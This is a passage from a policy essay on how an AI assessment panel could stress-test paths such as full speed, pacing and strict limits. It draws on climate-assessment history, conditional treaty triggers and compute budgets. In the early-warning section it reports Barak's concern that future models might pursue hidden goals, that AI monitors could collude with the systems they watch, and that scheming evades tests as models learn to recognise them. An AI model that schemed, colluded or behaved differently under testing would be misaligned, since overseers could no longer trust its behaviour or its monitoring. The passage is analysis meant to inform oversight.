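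Neutrality is much harder to maintain in the choices behind the findings, such as which paths to compare and which harms to count. Edenhofer, a former co-chair of the IPCC's working group on mitigation, argues with Kowarsch in *Cartography of policy paths* (2015) that researchers cannot give value-neutral advice even about means, because a means has side effects that may give people reason to change the goal. A government committed to a warming limit might reconsider it after learning how large-scale bioenergy would harm other things it values. Similarly, a government that wanted no superintelligence before 2040 might accept an earlier date if the only reliable path required inspectors to question thousands of researchers. Edenhofer and Kowarsch want assessors to work with the people affected to map several routes, with their side effects and trade-offs.

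A panel can follow that advice without claiming to be neutral. It could let supporters and critics of limits on AI each nominate research paths, report deaths, income and war risk separately, and let governments decide how to weigh them. It should also stay out of treaty talks. During the IPCC's first assessment, one working group also served as a forum for debating climate policy. Several developing countries distrusted a body dominated by rich ones, and negotiations moved to a separate UN committee in 1990.

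An assessment can also be too cautious. Mahony reports the criticism that the IPCC tends to "err on the side of least drama". Its fourth report left out extreme but very uncertain projections of sea-level rise, which coastal city planners would have wanted. An AI panel that left out loss of control because its members disagreed about it would repeat the mistake.

### Testing a policy across the paths

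The most direct use of the results is to stress-test a policy by asking how it would do in each plausible future and looking for those in which it fails. The futures have to vary several factors at once, because testing one at a time would miss how they interact. For example, Convergence Analysis points out that people might prefer AGI in twenty years to AGI in five, and easy alignment to hard alignment, yet still prefer the earlier date if alignment turned out to be easy.

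In this example with invented numbers, a government must choose between full speed, pacing and strict limits without knowing whether alignment is easy or hard. It counts each percentage point of catastrophe risk as one point of loss and measures the harm from delay on the same scale. It judges that harm to be 5 points for pacing and 15 for strict limits.

| Path | Cost of delay | Total loss if alignment is easy | Total loss if alignment is hard | Largest regret |
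|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 0 | 2 | 60 | 30 |
| Pacing | 5 | 6 | 45 | 15 |
| Strict limits | 15 | 16 | 30 | 14 |

If p is the chance that alignment is hard, the expected losses are

full speed: 2 + 58p

pacing: 6 + 39p

strict limits: 16 + 14p

Full speed has the lowest expected loss when p is below about 21 percent, pacing does when p is between about 21 and 40 percent, and strict limits do when p is above 40 percent. The government only needs to judge which of these ranges p falls in.

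Some ministers will refuse to give a value for p. They could instead compare the paths by regret, which is how much worse a path turns out than the best choice for that future. Full speed is the best choice if alignment is easy, but if alignment is hard, it loses 60 points and strict limits lose only 30, so its regret is 30. Strict limits have the smallest worst-case regret, at 14, and pacing is next at 15.

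A robust policy does acceptably well in many futures, even if it is best in none. Pacing and strict limits both look robust: in every future, pacing is within 15 points of the best choice and strict limits are within 14. Choosing between them therefore depends on which losses a government considers acceptable, which is a value judgment. A government that couldn't accept a loss above 40 in any future would have to choose strict limits, while one that couldn't accept a loss above 10 if alignment is easy would have to rule them out.

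The cost of delay is another, and it matters more than anything else in the example. The next table changes only that number, so every risk estimate stays the same.

| Weight on delay | Pacing has the lowest expected loss when p is | Best path at p = 30% | Smallest worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 8–20% | Strict limits | Strict limits |
| As above | 21–40% | Pacing | Strict limits |
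| Double | 47–80% | Full speed | Pacing |

Three governments that agreed on every fact, including a 30 percent chance that alignment is hard, could each choose a different path. If the panel published only one column of total losses, it would be making that choice for them. Comparing paths by their largest regret also involves a judgment, because it gives an unlikely future as much weight as a likely one and depends on which options are listed. If the panel left strict limits off the list, the largest regret from pacing would fall from 15 to 4, because pacing would then be the best choice when alignment is hard.

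Some measures avoid most of this trouble because they cost little in any future. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (August 2026), write for the Institute for Progress (IFP), the think tank with the conditional plan for slowing AI research. They require each measure to pass five tests:

- It targets only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm.
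- It slows the spread of existing AI as little as possible.
- It costs little, or brings clear benefits, even if AI never automates its own research.
- It doesn't put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.
- It doesn't create a regulator that others could easily misuse.

Their list includes at least $84 million a year for the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and a consortium to develop verification technology. They say barely 50 people worldwide work on verification. Both measures would help prepare for pacing or strict limits, and neither would waste much if alignment proved easy.

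The tests still reflect the values of whoever wrote them. Strict limits would have trouble passing the second test however large the risk, so the list can't show whether preparation alone is enough. One of its seven areas is extending the American lead over China, which someone who fears a race would be unlikely to call low-regret.

### When one danger falls and another rises

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI and Harvard, gives a reason to test every measure against several dangers at once. In his July 2026 essay *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, he imagines that the arrival of AGI has gone very badly and considers what could have caused it: misuse, loss of control, concentration of power, a shift toward authoritarian countries, or a "hot mess" of many smaller failures combining. Some of these dangers call for more control over AI and others for wider distribution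 of it, so a measure against one can make another worse.

| Measure | Danger it reduces | Danger it can raise |
|---|---|---|
| Give only governments and trusted users the best models | Misuse | Concentration of power |
| Delete users' data immediately | Surveillance | Undetected work on weapons |
| Pause new models but keep selling existing ones | Loss of control | A fiercer fight for customers before the pause ends |
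| Intrusive inspections during a pause | Cheating | Concentration of power |

Barak also doubts that a pause would automatically help society adapt, since governments reacted quickly to COVID-19 but slowly to climate change. He thinks a better reason to pause is to gain time for safety research. A pause could also entrench the leading companies, as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty entrenched the countries that already had the bomb. He still wants a verified pause to be an option, and he was pleasantly surprised that *AI 2040* combines control with public research and broad access.

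He favors wide access to strong models, which is also his employer's business, and he assumes that monitoring will catch most misuse. A panel could test that assumption by running an open-access path twice, once with good monitoring and once with poor. His list of steps that help in most futures is less contentious and includes safety research, screening orders for synthetic DNA, laws against AI surveillance and better AI for the bodies that oversee governments.

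Barak guesses that if AGI turns out badly, the "hot mess" is the most likely form. In one version, job losses turn the public against AI, a terrorist attack leads Washington to restrict new models, and China starts a secret program in response. None of these events would count as a catastrophe in a fault tree for misuse or loss of control, so a stress test would need to include combinations of moderate shocks as well as single disasters.

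### Watching which path the world is on

Early-warning indicators are measurements that show early which path the world is following. The worked example gives a rough estimate of their value. At p = 30 percent, pacing is the best choice without further evidence, with an expected loss of 17.7 points. A government that could learn whether alignment is easy or hard before choosing would go at full speed if it is easy and impose strict limits if it is hard, for an expected loss of 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 30 = 10.4. A perfect indicator would therefore reduce the expected loss by 7.3 points. An indicator that was right 80 percent of the time, whether alignment is easy or hard, would reduce it by about 3.5.

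Barak's essay suggests judging the difficulty of alignment partly by whether new models begin to pursue hidden goals. In his view, today's models fail in ways related to their task, such as following the letter of an instruction but missing its purpose. They do not generally pretend to do one task while secretly pursuing an unrelated goal, which is why developers can still use AI to monitor AI. If later models began to pursue hidden goals, monitors might collude with the systems they monitor, and the estimate of p should rise sharply. Barak accepts that such scheming will become harder to detect as models get better at recognizing tests, so repeated tests that find none would be weaker evidence than they seem.

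Low scores on tests of dangerous capabilities are more informative than high scores. A model that cannot answer hard questions about biology probably can't help anyone build a biological weapon, but a model that can answer them isn't necessarily dangerous. The AI researcher Luca Righetti therefore proposes first identifying what evidence would convince policymakers, such as a controlled trial of whether AI enables non-experts to make a biological weapon, and then designing practical tests based on it.

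Indicators also have to reach policymakers in time for them to act. *Agreements Have a Clock* places three-quarters of the danger of an 18-month takeoff in its last three months. A quarterly report could easily reach ministers too late, and an annual one would be almost useless in those months. The panel would need to take its readings early in the takeoff, when they are least dramatic.

Much of the data an assessment would need is inside companies, and bills before the US Congress would require them to share some of it. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would have developers report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and send the government confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Another bill would require reports on internal models that show, without being prompted, that they can speed up AI research. Fist and colleagues support these reporting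 rules but would leave disclosure about the science of AI progress voluntary. A panel that relied on voluntary disclosure would probably get the least information from the companies making the fastest progress.

### Conditions that trigger limits

A trigger commits governments beforehand to a specific action when an indicator reaches a certain value. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty with two triggers in sequence. The first is a compute threshold, above which AI safety institutes audit a model during development, with access to its inner workings. The second is a finding by the institutes that the model poses an unacceptable risk, whether through loss of control, another malfunction or misuse. The model's government must then make sure development pauses.

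The treaty would have to include the United States and China, and ideally it would cover military as well as civilian models. Private auditors would check companies' security and management, and cloud providers would report how much compute their customers use. Unlike some earlier proposals, the treaty would make no exception for an international laboratory.

The treaty is attractive because governments can sign it without agreeing on how dangerous AI is. A government that expects no danger would expect the second trigger never to operate, though it would still have to accept the audits. In a 2024 op-ed in Time, the treaty's backers wrote that it would leave existing AI and future single-purpose systems alone.

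Measuring compute is easier than choosing the threshold for the compute trigger. Scholefield and colleagues found proposals for international thresholds ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a factor of 10,000. They would have the safety institutes set the number and revise it as algorithms improved.

The risk trigger is harder to apply, because no existing test could show whether a model meets a limit as strict as the op-ed's example, a 0.002 percent chance per year of losing control. The AI Futures Project's example of 1 percent a month allows more than 5,000 times as much risk over a year. Scholefield and colleagues call evaluation an immature science, and the UK's own institute has said that tests cannot yet certify a system as safe. Applying the 0.002 percent limit literally would probably ban advanced general AI altogether, and interpreting it loosely would leave the decision to the institutes.

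The treaty also does not specify what happens if the institutes cannot establish whether a model poses an unacceptable risk. It says only that they should be convinced the model does not, and that a pause follows if they determine that it does. Inconclusive assessments could be the most common result, because METR's reviewers doubted Anthropic's evidence of low risk while still guessing that the risk was low. A safety rule would stop development in such cases, while a rule meant to protect innovation would let it continue. Governments would have to choose a rule before signing, since some would later see the same result as a reason to stop and others as a reason to continue.

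A panel could estimate how much time each trigger for a halt would leave before a takeoff ends. Under the formulas in Gan's model, a halt triggered halfway up the capability scale would leave three months of an 18-month takeoff. A trigger a quarter of the way up would leave seven months, and one a tenth of the way up would leave twelve. Institutes that need four months to audit an AI model and agree on the result would not finish in time with the halfway trigger. These figures rest on illustrative inputs, but other teams could make the same calculation with their own models.

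Limits also need a condition for ending them. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined treaties on arms, climate and the ozone layer and found none that set specific criteria for ending the whole agreement once it had achieved its purpose. Most deal only with a country that wants to leave early. Finke judges possible conditions by how accurately they track the risk, how easily everyone can verify them, how much sovereignty they preserve and whether earlier treaties have used them. More accurate conditions are usually harder to verify. For example, "alignment is solved" would track the risk accurately, but nobody could say exactly when it was true. Anyone can check whether five years have passed, but that doesn't measure the risk.

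A council of experts could judge the risk instead. However, governments may weigh unemployment against extinction differently from the council, or be more or less cautious, and would see its verdict as a limit on their sovereignty. The same objection would apply to an assessment panel whose estimates automatically switched limits on or off. Finke recommends a fixed period of limits, during which a new organization would work out the conditions for lifting them. Countries could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances after giving four months' notice, which is the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data center so far. In Gan's model, a country has 5.7 months to respond to a secret program that starts two years into a pause, so four months of warning from a country that left openly would help a good deal.

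### Does AI have a carbon budget?

Negotiators find it easier to bargain over a number they all accept. Climate talks have one in the carbon budget, the total amount of CO2 that people can still emit without passing a temperature limit. Scientists can calculate it because, as *A framework to estimate and track remaining carbon budgets* explains, warming is roughly proportional to all the CO2 ever released. If each trillion tonnes added 0.45°C and governments would accept another 0.18°C, countries could emit 400 billion more tonnes and would negotiate how to divide that amount. According to Lahn (2020), in *A history of the global carbon budget*, scientists explicitly intended the idea to mediate between research and policymaking.

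Compute looks like the natural equivalent of carbon for AI regulation. The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) argues that AI regulators, like carbon markets, can start from an input they can measure, and that compute is even easier to count because it relies on chips, data centers and electricity. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes tradable allowances for FLOP to save energy and make AI more accessible. The allowances would cover only the compute that runs models for consumers, because the paper treats a cap on all AI development as harsh and unrealistic. Counting FLOP works reasonably well for saving energy, since every operation uses some electricity.

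A compute budget modelled on the carbon budget works much less well for catastrophic risks. A tonne of CO2 has about the same effect whoever emits it and, within limits, whenever they do, but the effect of a FLOP depends on who uses it and when. A hundred runs of 10^24 FLOP don't produce the same model as one run of 10^26, and safety research can make the same capability less dangerous. Measuring effective compute would correct for better algorithms, but estimates of their yearly gain differ so widely that a budget based on it would give negotiators little firm basis for an agreement.

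Time may be a better unit. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb, so that others could react if it broke the agreement. The response window in Gan's model serves the same purpose for an AI pause, and it shrinks as compute grows. With Gan's assumed costs and benefits, cooperation is no longer worthwhile once the window is shorter than 6.89 months. Like a carbon budget, the window runs down if nobody acts, and both sides can see how much is left.

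Unlike a carbon budget, the window can grow again, for instance if governments remove chips. Countries also can't divide it among themselves, and it differs between rivals. A follower with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months to catch up, which would require about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. Each side would therefore have reason to argue over the other's window, and a panel that published estimates by several teams would at least give them a common range. The accuracy of these estimates also depends on how well the teams can estimate the speed of a secret program, which nobody has observed.

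### How an assessment could backfire

Scenarios can make guesses look like measurements, especially in a table that gives 18.9 months or a 21 percent threshold. Users of RCP8.5 showed how easily people forget a scenario's assumptions, and few ministers would read warnings in the text. It would be better to state each result together with the condition it depends on, as in "Pacing is best if you think the chance that alignment is hard is between 21 and 40 percent." The assessment could also show the same result with the weight on delay halved and doubled, so that readers can see how fragile it is. If it published no numbers, ministers would still rely on guesses when they made decisions, and nobody else could check those guesses.

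The assessment might also speed up the race by showing how large the prize is. If the panel reported that the first country to finish would control the outcome, a government could treat that as a reason to hurry. Sociologists have long known that predictions can help bring themselves about, and in Gan's model, an open race remains a stable outcome even when an agreement is possible. This objection is partly right, but companies and governments already advertise the prize, and a comparison of paths would also show the risk of racing. The panel should be more careful with technical detail. It could estimate how long a secret program would take without describing which methods would make it fastest.

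The objection with the most historical support is that an assessment gives governments an excuse to wait. Skeptical Science lists the targets that climate negotiators adopted between 1992 and 2015, from stable greenhouse gas concentrations to percentage cuts in emissions to temperature limits. Each came with new models and a new promised technology, such as nuclear power, carbon capture or CO2 removal. Mahony cites critics who say modelers kept policymakers engaged by assuming enough future CO2 removal to make targets look reachable, despite the lack of real emissions cuts. A path in which a short pause solves alignment could reassure ministers responsible for AI in the same way.

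Waiting for better evidence is sometimes right. In the worked example, at p = 30 percent, even a perfect answer is worth 7.3 points, so a government should not wait for it if waiting would lose more than that. Before the answer arrives, a government can also fund verification, require incident reports and agree on triggers, all of which would be useful on most paths. A panel could discourage open-ended delay by giving, with each uncertain result, the date by which a decision would be needed to keep the option available.

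### Whether climate scenarios changed decisions

Three decades of climate policy have not clearly shown that scenarios change what governments do. Scenarios come up in discussions of national climate targets, company plans and lawsuits, according to *How Do ‘Future Climate Scenarios’ Shape Climate Science and Inform Policy?* (Merner, 2025). But a government may cite whichever scenario supports what it already intended to do.

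The strongest case that the IPCC has influenced policy is the run-up to the 2015 Paris Agreement. Its fifth report made carbon budgets for 1.5°C and 2°C central to its findings, and governments then adopted those two limits as their shared goal. But Inside Story gives much of the credit for the agreement to a broad coalition of civil society groups that had worked toward it for five years. The budgets may have given campaigners and diplomats a common language but not the will to act. Annual CO2 emissions rose by about two-thirds between 1990, when the IPCC published its first report, and 2018.

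Scenarios have had a clearer effect on which options governments consider. Power stations that burn plants and store the CO2 were an unproven idea when modelers included them in many low-emission scenarios. Since 2015 they have increasingly appeared in national policy plans as a serious option. Mahony cites research that describes the IPCC as a "corridor-maker", because the routes it assesses come to look like the only ones available. An AI panel's choice of paths would therefore be at least as influential as its estimates for each path. If the panel left out a treaty with open research, or a path with no limits, governments might stop considering it.

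Nobody can observe what the last thirty years would have been like without the IPCC, so its influence is hard to measure. An AI panel could collect better evidence of its own influence from the start by asking officials in several governments, before each report, which path they would choose and why, then asking again after they had read it. If their choices never changed, or changed only toward what their governments already preferred, the panel would know within a year or two that its reports were not informing decisions.
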